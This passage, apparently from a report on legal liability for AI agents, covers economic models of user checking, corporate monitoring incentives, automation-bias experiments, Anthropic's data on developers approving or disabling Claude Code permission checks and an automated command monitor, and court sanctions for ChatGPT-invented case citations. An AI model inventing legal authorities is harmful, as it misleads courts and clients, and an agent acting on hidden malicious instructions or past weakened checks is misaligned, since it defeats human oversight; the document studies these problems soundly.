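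| The provider if she checked, but a court can verify only that she did so | Checks, and builds whatever she finds | $10,000 | $7,000 | $500 |

The third rule looks best at this accuracy, since it gives the engineer a reason to check properly and leaves the provider some reason to improve. But it still encourages too many checks, because she would check at any accuracy up to about 95%, including levels so low that she shouldn't use the AI at all.

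The fourth rule has the worst result. The engineer spends $2,000 on checking to avoid $10,000 in expected damages, then ignores what she learns. She does this at any accuracy up to 96%, and would do it at practically any accuracy if the "check" were only a click. Rubber-stamping is in her interest because the court can see that she checked but not what she found.

When the AI is very accurate, neither version of the compromise helps. The user stops checking and becomes liable again, so the provider has no reason to improve the AI further.

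De Chiara and colleagues conclude that if a court can verify both that the user checked and what the check found, simple user liability is never strictly the best of the rules they compare. They add that such proof may be unavailable, or may cost more to litigate than it is worth. Splitting the damages between user and provider also has a drawback, because a larger share for the user improves checking but weakens the provider's incentive.

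### A bad contract usually hurts the user

The main model concerns harm to third parties. When a shopping agent orders the wrong ink, however, most of the loss falls on the user, so a liability rule has a different effect.

If the user suffers all the harm herself, making her liable does not increase her incentive to supervise her software agent, because she would bear the loss even if the law had no rule. Attribution in a contract case therefore preserves an incentive she already has, which the law would remove by moving the loss to somebody else.

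A user who bears her own losses checks efficiently, but a provider that bears none of them still has no reason to make improvements the user can't see. This is roughly the position under UETA, which usually leaves the loss with the user.

Real providers are probably under more pressure than this. The model has one provider and one sale, whereas real customers can choose whether to return, and they talk to each other. A provider can also volunteer to pay, as Microsoft did in 2023 when it announced that it would protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and also commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement. A shopping agent's provider could make a similar promise about wrong orders. A customer might reasonably take it as evidence that wrong orders were rare, but she would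 also stop checking for them.

### Monitoring that produces evidence

In the footbridge example, a check never increases the user's liability. But supervision often leaves records, which other people can use against the person who made them.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, worked out the consequences for companies whose employees break the law. American companies are generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, however hard the company tried to prevent them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain why such strict liability may discourage monitoring. Monitoring deters some violations, which saves the company money, but it also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the rest.

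This example doubles the number of violations in their numerical example. A company pays a $100 fine for each violation the authorities detect. Without monitoring, its employees commit ten violations and the authorities detect 20% of them, so the company expects to pay $200. With monitoring, the employees commit six, but the authorities detect 50% of them, so the company expects to pay $300. Monitoring prevents four violations but raises the company's expected fines by $100, in addition to the cost of the monitoring itself.

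Raising the fine doesn't help. At $1,000 per violation, the company expects to pay $2,000 without monitoring and $3,000 with it, so it has even more reason not to monitor.

This problem affects only some kinds of supervision. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that expose wrongdoing from measures that make it harder, such as locks on a pharmaceutical warehouse or tight controls on cash. A lock creates no evidence, so strict liability encourages companies to install one. For software agents, a spending cap is like the lock, whereas reading the agent's past conversations can expose wrongdoing, so the problem can affect it.

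### Smaller fines for firms that monitor and report

Arlen and Kraakman propose two levels of fine, a lower one for companies that monitor properly and report what they find, and a higher one for all others. They set each fine by dividing the harm from a violation by the chance of detecting it.

Suppose each violation in the example does $50 of harm. The lower fine is $50 divided by 50%, or $100, and the higher fine is $50 divided by 20%, or $250. A company that doesn't monitor expects to pay $500, for two detected violations at $250 each. A company that monitors expects to pay $300, for three at $100 each. A company will therefore monitor if monitoring costs less than $200, which is the harm it prevents.

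They would not let the company off completely, because a company that paid nothing for the six violations that still happen would do too much of whatever leads to them and neglect the locks.

The gap between the fines must also be large enough to persuade a company to report a violation it has already found. If the authorities have a 50% chance of finding out, staying silent risks a $250 fine and so costs $125 on average. Reporting costs $100, so the company reports. If the chance is 30%, silence costs only $75 on average, and the higher fine would have to be above $333 for the company to report.

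This requires a court to decide whether the company monitored well enough, which is difficult. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to be better at assessing equipment than human effort. A judge can find out whether a brokerage recorded all its telephone calls, but it is harder to tell how carefully anyone listened to them. Similarly, it is easier to check that a company kept its software agent's logs than how carefully anyone read them. If courts gave companies credit for keeping logs, companies would keep plenty of them but might not read them much.

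### Eleven companies in thirty years

Since November 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines have provided for a lower fine if an organization had an effective compliance programme, meaning a system for preventing and detecting crimes by its own people. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022) found in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that courts gave this reduction to 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced in the fiscal years 1992 to 2021. None of those 11 had reported its own offence.

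Only 2,421 of the organizations were eligible for the credit because courts didn't apply the fine guidelines to the rest, partly because those guidelines exclude most environmental offences and some others. The 11 that received it were still less than half of one percent of the eligible group. Most of the others had done nothing to earn the credit, since only 398 of all the organizations had a compliance programme of any kind before sentencing. Seventy percent had fewer than 50 employees, and firms that small may never have heard of compliance programmes.

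These figures don't show that the incentive failed. A company whose programme works may have no crime to answer for. Federal prosecutors have also weighed compliance programmes since 1999 when deciding whether to charge a company, so the companies with the best programmes may never have reached court. Still, a manager who looked only at sentencing outcomes would find little reason to build a compliance programme. Arlen and Kraakman concluded in 1997 that the guidelines did not give companies proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

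Giving credit for compliance systems more freely is also risky. *Organizational Misconduct* argues that courts and agencies know too little about which systems work, so credit for having one encourages "largely cosmetic" systems that reduce liability but not misconduct. If courts can't tell good monitoring from bad, they will either refuse credit to almost everyone or give it for monitoring that only looks effective.

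### Would users avoid reading their agents' logs?

The closest thing to agent logs in Arlen and Kraakman's article is a securities firm's recordings of its brokers' calls, which it makes to guard against fraud. They mention Princeton Newport, whose trading records led the government to suspect an employee of illegal trading. The government later obtained evidence against the firm itself from its documents and taped calls.

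A business could face the same problem with an AI sales agent. Suppose the agent wrongly tells 100 customers that a warranty covers water damage, and each loses $50. Only ten realize the mistake and complain, so the business pays $500. If the business had reviewed the agent's conversations early on, it could have corrected the agent after 40 customers and prevented $3,000 in losses. But the review would also have produced a list of 40 customers with a claim. If all 40 obtained that list, the business would pay $2,000, which is $1,500 more than it pays without the review.

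Some differences between software agents and brokers make monitoring less worthwhile, and others make it more so. A broker who knows they are being recorded may behave better even if nobody plays back the recording. Keeping a log doesn't lower a software agent's error rate, so the business using the agent benefits only by reading the log and fixing what is wrong. However, one repair can stop an error for good. And if the provider keeps a full log anyway, and customers' lawyers can obtain it, the business adds little to its liability by reading it first. The business is then tempted to choose a provider that deletes its logs quickly.

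The argument is much weaker for ordinary contracts and payments, because the counterparty usually knows about the act already. If an agent orders 4,000 cartridges, the seller will ask for payment whether or not the buyer reads the log. Arlen and Kraakman make the same point about companies, whose own investigations can't increase their liability if that liability is already obvious. If the authorities detect every violation in the earlier example with $100 fines, monitoring that reduces violations from ten to six saves the company $400 in fines. A user bound to an agent's purchases similarly has good reason to find errors early and little reason to avoid learning about them. The exception is a rule under which knowledge itself weakens the user's case, as it may under the UN test for unexpected acts.

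So the danger is greatest for errors that hurt people who don't notice them, such as small overcharges or misleading sales talk. For those errors, binding a business more strictly to its agent's acts could mean that fewer of its people check what the agent does.

### Users who can't pay

Each of these incentives weakens if the liable person can't pay in full, like the earlier firm with $20,000 in assets. The economist Steven Shavell described the general problem, which is that such people take too little care and take up risky activities too readily.

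Both effects appear in the footbridge example. If the engineer is liable for the full $100,000 but can pay only $50,000, and her reputational loss is again $10,000, she checks when the AI's accuracy is between about 18% and 75%. An engineer who could pay in full would check between 33% and 93%. At 80% accuracy she therefore builds without checking, and at 25% she uses an AI that she ought not to use. If she could pay only $30,000, she would never check, because even a recommendation she knew to be a hallucination would be no worse for her than the standard design.

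Inability to pay also undermines the remedy for companies. If a company can't pay more than $100 per violation, the higher fine of $250 has no added effect. The company faces the same $100 whether or not it monitors, so it is better off not monitoring.

Convicted companies often cannot pay what they owe. Grilli and colleagues report that 34.4% of the organizations in their data could not pay the whole fine. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of organizations convicted of federal crimes from 1984 to 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. Convicted firms are not typical of those that use software agents, but a small firm or a shell company with a capable agent could easily commit itself to more than it owns.

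Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government could inspect such a company's monitoring before anything goes wrong and fine it for poor monitoring alone, which the company can afford because the harm hasn't yet used up its assets. The law could also make the provider liable for whatever the user can't pay, which would give the provider a reason to limit what a poor user's agent can spend. De Chiara and colleagues assume that everyone can pay, but they cite earlier work by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier in which making manufacturers cover such a shortfall may be desirable.

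Counterparties can also protect themselves by taking payment first. If an office pays for ink before it ships, the office's wealth hardly matters to the seller. The risk of nonpayment is larger when an agent can sign a lease or order goods on credit, because the bill arrives months later, when the user may not have the money.

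## Experiments on accountability and checking automated advice

Economic models of liability assume that people check more carefully if they will have to pay for the errors they miss. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested the similar idea that people check automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for the results. People often do, but telling them that they are responsible doesn't always work. The experiments also seldom expose participants to the financial losses that users could face under a binding rule.

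### Students and pilots in simulated flights

The question arose in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the pilot's work. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They steered with a joystick, which took most of their attention, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told those students that the map and gauges were always right but warned them that the aid could be wrong.

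Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the gauge or map that contradicted the aid was on the same screen.

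Excessive trust doesn't explain this. On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time. Under the checking formula, people who overestimate the error rate should check too much, but these students were busy with the joystick and checked too little. Evidently, a user can know that an agent makes mistakes and still not check its work enough.

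The students still did better overall with the aid than without it. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. So people can be better off using a fairly good aid even if they rely on it too much.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the same kind of simulated flight to test the effects of accountability. They held some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions and some for narrower parts of the task, and did not hold the rest accountable. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the aid hadn't announced and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

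That is encouraging for rules that bind users, because a user who must pay for whatever the agent buys is accountable for the overall result. It is less so for firms that judge employees on something else, such as how many orders they clear in an hour, because those employees are accountable for speed rather than for catching mistakes.

Mosier and colleagues got a weaker result from professional pilots, who flew simulated routes where they could make the same two kinds of error. Imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. But when the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that some pilots felt accountable anyway, both for their performance and for how they used the automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it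 and made fewer errors.

Feeling accountable may not have caused the pilots to check, since a conscientious pilot is likely to do both. Pilots already have their employers, licences and lives to think about at work, so a researcher's demand may add little incentive to check. If that explains the difference between the students and the pilots, a binding rule should increase checking most among people who wouldn't otherwise feel accountable, such as a customer who regards a bad order as the software's fault.

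Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, varied both accountability and the reliability of an automated aid. Fifty-two students used the aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. It was right 80% of the time for some students and 60% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Accountability therefore seems to have helped when the aid was wrong more often.

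Simply telling people they are responsible may have no effect. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested ways to stop people from thoughtlessly accepting an AI system's recommendations about job applicants. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing that users were responsible for the final hiring decision didn't help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single score did.

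Kupfer and colleagues' experiment concerned responsibility for a task, which they distinguish from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify a decision. They suggest that the feeling of responsibility can fade because people who share a task with a machine may unconsciously leave part of the responsibility to it, as they would with a co-worker. A bank's notice that customers are responsible for their agents' payments is much closer to the message in the hiring experiment than to a demand for an explanation, and it can change who pays without making anyone check more carefully.

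### Judging the outcome or the process

Outcome accountability means being judged on the result, and process accountability means being judged on how one reached it. If the office owner compares the numbers as carefully as anyone could expect and the wrong cartridge still arrives, she has failed under outcome accountability but not under process accountability.

Earlier researchers had warned that holding people accountable for outcomes tends to make their judgments worse. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be accountable for outcomes, for process, for both or for neither.

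The accountable forecasters did better than the rest. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for process shared their knowledge more effectively, which made observers more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for process alone and shared knowledge better than those accountable for outcomes alone.

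A rule that binds users to their agents' acts is a form of outcome accountability. Under UETA, a user owes the seller the same amount whether or not they checked what the agent did. Arlen and Kraakman's smaller fines for companies that monitor properly would add some process accountability. So would a legal credit for clicking "approve", but a click is a poor measure of how carefully the user reviewed the act.

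The forecasting tournament offers some support for judging users by outcomes. However, forecasters answer many questions and find out how well they did, while an office that buys ink gets very little feedback. Suppose the office orders once a week, the agent gets 3% of orders wrong and a check catches 70% of the errors. Over a year, an owner who never checks has about a one-in-five chance of receiving no wrong orders. An owner who checks every order still has more than a one-in-three chance of receiving at least one. Her 52 checks catch about one error a year, so she could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time.

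Process accountability doesn't have this problem, since a colleague can see today whether she compared the numbers. Its weakness is that people may do whatever looks good to the person judging them. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often put in more effort and make better decisions, but that guessing what a third party wants can make some decisions worse. An employee whose boss is proud of the firm's new purchasing agent might find it easier to explain approving a bad order than blocking a good one. Outcome accountability is better in this respect, because the wrong cartridge costs the owner $80 however well she explains herself.

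### How a bill differs from an interview

In a typical laboratory study, the accountable person knows she will have to explain herself to a researcher shortly after the task. The user of a software agent faces a loss that probably won't happen and, if it does, may not come to light for months and may be hard to trace to one careless click.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's dealings with automation, one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and one by Shah and Bliss. He pointed out that the experimenter had been in the room in past research, and that people comply more when an authority figure is present. Most of the experiments were also short, so nobody knew how long the effects lasted. Results from students in the first hour of a study may not apply to an owner placing her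 two-hundredth ink order.

Wilkins tried to test whether accountability works without an authority figure present. He had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, which he took as suggestive evidence that accountability works even without an authority figure. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that the accountable players took more time.

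This evidence only weakly supports the idea that liability improves checking. The players were cooperating with the software, not looking for its mistakes, and people can take more time without catching more errors. The comparison group also believed that nobody was recording their actions, not just that they wouldn't have to justify them, so some of the effect may come from being watched.

The experiments may, however, understate how much liability can increase checking. An awkward interview is a small penalty compared with a contract that could lose a firm $100,000. For big contracts, a binding rule might produce much more checking than any of these studies did, as long as the firm could cover the loss. For small purchases such as printer ink, it would probably produce less.

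### Reviewing AI advice and agents' commands

More recent studies give a clearer idea of how many errors people catch, although none tested what would happen if reviewers had to pay for the errors they missed. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists thought a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

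According to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists depended less on the suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

These percentages don't carry over directly to hospitals, where radiologists use real products and a wrong reading can harm a patient, and they don't mean that doctors should avoid AI. In another experiment that BrainFacts describes, AI advice raised 40 clinicians' accuracy at spotting torn knee ligaments from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias caused almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than 2% of all readings. As in the simulated flights, people followed some bad advice but still did better overall.

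Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on approving an agent's actions. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask a developer for permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", a second automated system decides instead. The experiment compared the two methods using 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

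Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused to approve their command. The automated system blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. Requiring approval from both the person and the system would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the system alone, so review by more than a thousand people would have added very little protection.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Growing boredom would explain this, but part of the drop may reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner. The automated system's performance didn't change as sessions got longer.

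Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. A more basic limitation is that the testers had little to lose, since they worked in an environment set up for the study with none of their own code at risk. A developer whose own database was in danger might review more carefully. The experiment therefore shows how badly people can review when they bear no loss, but not how much better they would do if they were liable for it.

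These studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but people caught fewer than half of the errors in each:

| Who was checking | How often the machine was wrong | How often people avoided the error |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka's students, given instructions by an aid | 6 wrong instructions in 100 events | 35% |
| Radiologists, in *Augmentation or erosion* | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
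| Anthropic's testers, approving commands | 1 dangerous command per session | 14% |

The ink example assumed that a check catches 70% of wrong orders, which looks optimistic for an ordinary person clicking through requests. If the true figure were 14%, a $1 check at a 3% error rate would save the owner only about 34 cents. But the 14% is an average over everyone who clicked, including people who approved requests without reviewing them. If real review catches 70% of dangerous commands and approval without review catches none, a 14% average would mean that about one tester in five was reviewing. In that case the check may be worth making, and the problem is getting people to make it.

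Users may need more than motivation to supervise their agents. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to identify what overseeing an agent requires. People have to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour, and step in before a small error spreads. A binding rule gives users a reason to seek these things, but the provider decides whether most of them are available. Passi and Singh therefore want the firms that build and deploy agents to share the burden of oversight.

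Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that explanations of automated advice help mainly when following them is easier than doing the task unaided and when users have an incentive to look closely. People under pressure to work fast may start accepting advice routinely, whatever explanation they are shown.

### What developers do at work

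Anthropic's data on ordinary use suggest the paid testers weren't unusual. Developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and many have arranged not to see them. By June 2026, almost half of active users of its command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

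The same developers reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they want something else rather than because they caught an error, but at that rate they are evidently reading the plans. Plans come up less often than commands, cover more work and call for a decision that only the developer can make. They are also easier to read than most shell commands.

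Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm (on the scale of deleting rows from a production database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is evidence that people approve harmful commands in real work, but it doesn't show how much of the gap auto mode caused, because developers chose which mode to use and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

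In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation that it can withstand malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, a limit similar to a spending cap on a shopping agent.

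A developer who stops approving commands may still supervise the agent. She may watch it and interrupt when something looks wrong, which doesn't show up in an approval rate, or she may check the finished work. Anthropic reports that engineers at Adobe and Nuro let agents run in auto mode and then review the completed code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

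### Telling rubber-stamping from justified approval

An approval rate of 97% sounds damning, and Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click by reflex. But most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and, as with the owner's 200 signed carts, the record means little until one knows how many were bad. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad:

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Bad requests caught |
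|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 980 | 20 |
| Catches 70% of bad requests and wrongly rejects 1% of sound ones | 976 | 14 |
| Rejects 3% of requests at random | 970 | 0 or 1 |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 |

The reviewer with the lowest approval rate catches almost no bad requests, and the perfect reviewer approves more requests than the one who makes some mistakes. A court or employer that treated a high approval rate as proof of carelessness would encourage people to reject a few sound requests to look careful.

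The radiologists' ratings also illustrate that willingness to disagree with a machine helps little unless people disagree when it is wrong. The radiologists departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply accepting everything, but they still rated most of the cases with wrong suggestions incorrectly.

Detecting rubber-stamping requires comparing how a person treats bad requests with how she treats good ones. Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison. Developers in ordinary use reject 3% of requests, most of which are presumably sound, while testers who had already seen 50 requests rejected 5% of the dangerous ones. The two groups were different people doing different work, but if the figures are comparable, the tired testers hardly distinguished dangerous commands from routine ones. Testers early in a session did better, though not well, rejecting 17% of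 the dangerous requests.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with advice from a panel of AIs. The researchers recorded each person's own answer before the advice, then measured separately how people responded to good and bad advice. One measure counts how often someone with the right answer keeps it when the advice is wrong. This measure would be hard to apply to a shopping agent, because the owner doesn't normally choose a product herself before seeing the agent's choice, and wouldn't need the agent if she did.

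It is more practical to plant errors in the stream of requests, as Anthropic's vendor did, and count how many the reviewer stops. Ten planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors has about a 95% chance of stopping at least five of them, while one who catches 14% has less than a 1% chance. The test should also count the sound requests that the reviewer rejects, because otherwise she could pass by rejecting everything.

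The errors must be ones that a reasonable check would reveal. A reviewer who opens the right page, compares the numbers and misses a well-hidden fault has still done a real review. Records of what people looked at can help distinguish a failed review from no review. If the owner approved the cartridge order without opening the page that lists compatible printers, she can't have checked compatibility there, though she might have looked at the old cartridge. Approving a long command in half a second is stronger evidence that she didn't review it, because nobody can read that fast.

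Experimenters can easily plant a known error in an ink order, where the cartridge either fits or doesn't, but this is much harder for decisions with no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is difficult to prove partly because nobody may know what an unbiased person would have decided. If a manager accepts an agent's choice of supplier and the supplier turns out badly, that doesn't prove the manager was biased, because a careful manager might have made the same choice.

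A low catch rate also doesn't show that the user should have checked more. Suppose a developer needs ten seconds to read a request properly, which costs 20 cents of her time, and that reading catches 70% of dangerous commands. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, reading them all is worthwhile only if a dangerous command does more than about $2,900 of damage. A developer working on a spare copy of some code can reasonably approve requests without reading them. If her agent can delete the company's customer records, she should read the requests or, better, remove the agent's ability to delete those records.

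## Court sanctions for unchecked AI citations

Lawyers in American federal courts have more reason to check a machine's work than the participants in the laboratory experiments on accountability. They sign what they file, judges can punish them by name, and licensing authorities can take away their licenses. Some have still filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT made up, without looking up any of them.

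### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes a lawyer responsible for a court filing, whoever or whatever drafted it. Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* states that at least one lawyer must sign every written motion, or the party must sign if they have no lawyer. Whoever files the paper certifies that they believe, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it.

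Rule 11 does not list the steps that make an inquiry reasonable. Its drafters thought it obvious that somebody must read a paper before filing it, according to their notes in Crushendo's *Rule 11*. An honest belief is not enough to satisfy the rule. In *Business Guides* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld sanctions against a company whose president had signed a court application without a reasonable inquiry.

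A judge who finds a breach can impose a penalty, make the lawyer pay the other side's legal fees, or refer the lawyer for professional discipline. The law firm normally shares responsibility. The sanction must be no more severe than deterrence requires.

An opponent who asks for sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. This avoids some needless disputes, but it also lets a lawyer leave the checking to the opponent and withdraw whatever errors the opponent finds. A judge who acts without a request need not offer the 21 days but, in the federal circuit that includes New York, must find bad faith, which is more than carelessness.

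### Mata v. Avianca: no inquiry at all

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases that would extend the deadline, and it invented several. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for "flow" and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

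In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel held that signing a filing without any inquiry was an act of bad faith, but that an inadequate inquiry might not be. That gives lawyers a reason to do some checking, but not necessarily to do it well. If a judge considers sanctions without a request from the other side, even a hasty check that missed a fake citation might protect the lawyer.

Lawyers take a serious risk if they ignore a problem they find when checking a citation. Schwartz searched for one of the cases, couldn't find it and relied on it anyway, which Castel counted as bad faith. Refusing to check a suspected fake doesn't protect a lawyer either, because Castel treated deliberate avoidance as equivalent to knowledge.

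Avianca's lawyers reported on March 15, 2023 that they could not find cases Mata's lawyers had cited. Mata's lawyers did not admit using ChatGPT until May 25, and in the meantime they filed what they claimed were excerpts from the decisions. Judge Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted early what they had done, so the $5,000 partly penalized the cover-up.

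### Johnson v. Dunn: when fines seemed too weak

Two years later, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama concluded in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) that such fines were not working. Three lawyers were defending a former head of the state's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit, and five false citations appeared in two defense motions.

Matthew Reeves, a partner, took the citations from ChatGPT and added them to the drafts without checking them. William Cranford, who signed and filed both motions, corrected the grammar but did not normally check citations that came from his superiors. William Lunsford, who led the group, did not read the first motion and skimmed the second, partly because Reeves had already reviewed it. All three names appeared on both motions, but nobody had checked the citations. Their firm had warned its lawyers about unchecked AI citations in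 June 2023, and its policy required written permission and full checks.

Judge Anna Manasco reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite". The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a penalty that stopped nine careless lawyers in ten would still leave plenty of cases. Her sanctions were much harsher than a fine. She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them send her order to the clients, opponents and judges in all their pending cases.

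The firm asked for leniency because real cases supported the same legal points. Judge Manasco refused, calling the existence of those cases "pure luck" and saying that leniency would tempt lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusions to skip checking citations. She did release the firm from sanctions, because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct. This resembles the smaller fine that Arlen and Kraakman proposed for companies that monitor properly, although here the firm's policy had not led anyone to check the citations.

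EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* (2025) discusses whether the sanctions went too far and favours a calibrated approach. Some other judges have been similarly severe. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case over fictitious citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

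### Counting the failures

Citations invented by AI have also appeared in courts outside the United States. In a $21 million High Court dispute in England between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, quotes the judge's warning about "the dangers of relying on the product of AI without verification".

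Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of such decisions. It held 2,334 on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had invented. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions, and does not try to count every fake citation.

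Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database on October 12, 2026. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

Worldwide, though, the number of decisions fell over the first three quarters of 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions. His total grew by 150 between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 decisions date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of those added were from earlier quarters.

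### Does responsibility fail, or has AI use grown?

The rise up to 2026 could mean that personal responsibility doesn't make lawyers check. The publicity around Mata didn't end the problem, though Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, had once hoped it would. The lawyers in Johnson v. Dunn had warnings, a firm policy and good research databases, but they still didn't check their citations.

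But lawyers may also be using AI so much more that failures would rise even if they checked more carefully. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Those figures don't measure how many briefs they used it for. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of sampled 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, compared with almost none in 2022. The estimate depends heavily on method, since one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints under different settings. It is also weak evidence about lawyers, because KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* found the growth concentrated among people who had no lawyer.

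Invented figures for AI use and checking can reproduce the rise from 14 American lawyer cases to 207 in two opposite ways:

| | 2024 | 2025, if checking got worse | 2025, if checking improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 2,000 | 20,700 | 103,500 |
| Share of drafts with an invented case | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those that lawyers file uncorrected | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those that reach the database | 20% | 20% | 20% |
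| Recorded cases | 14 | 207 | 207 |

The fall in 2026 is just as ambiguous. The count could drop because AI tools invent fewer cases, even if nobody checks citations more, or because judges tire of writing about the problem.

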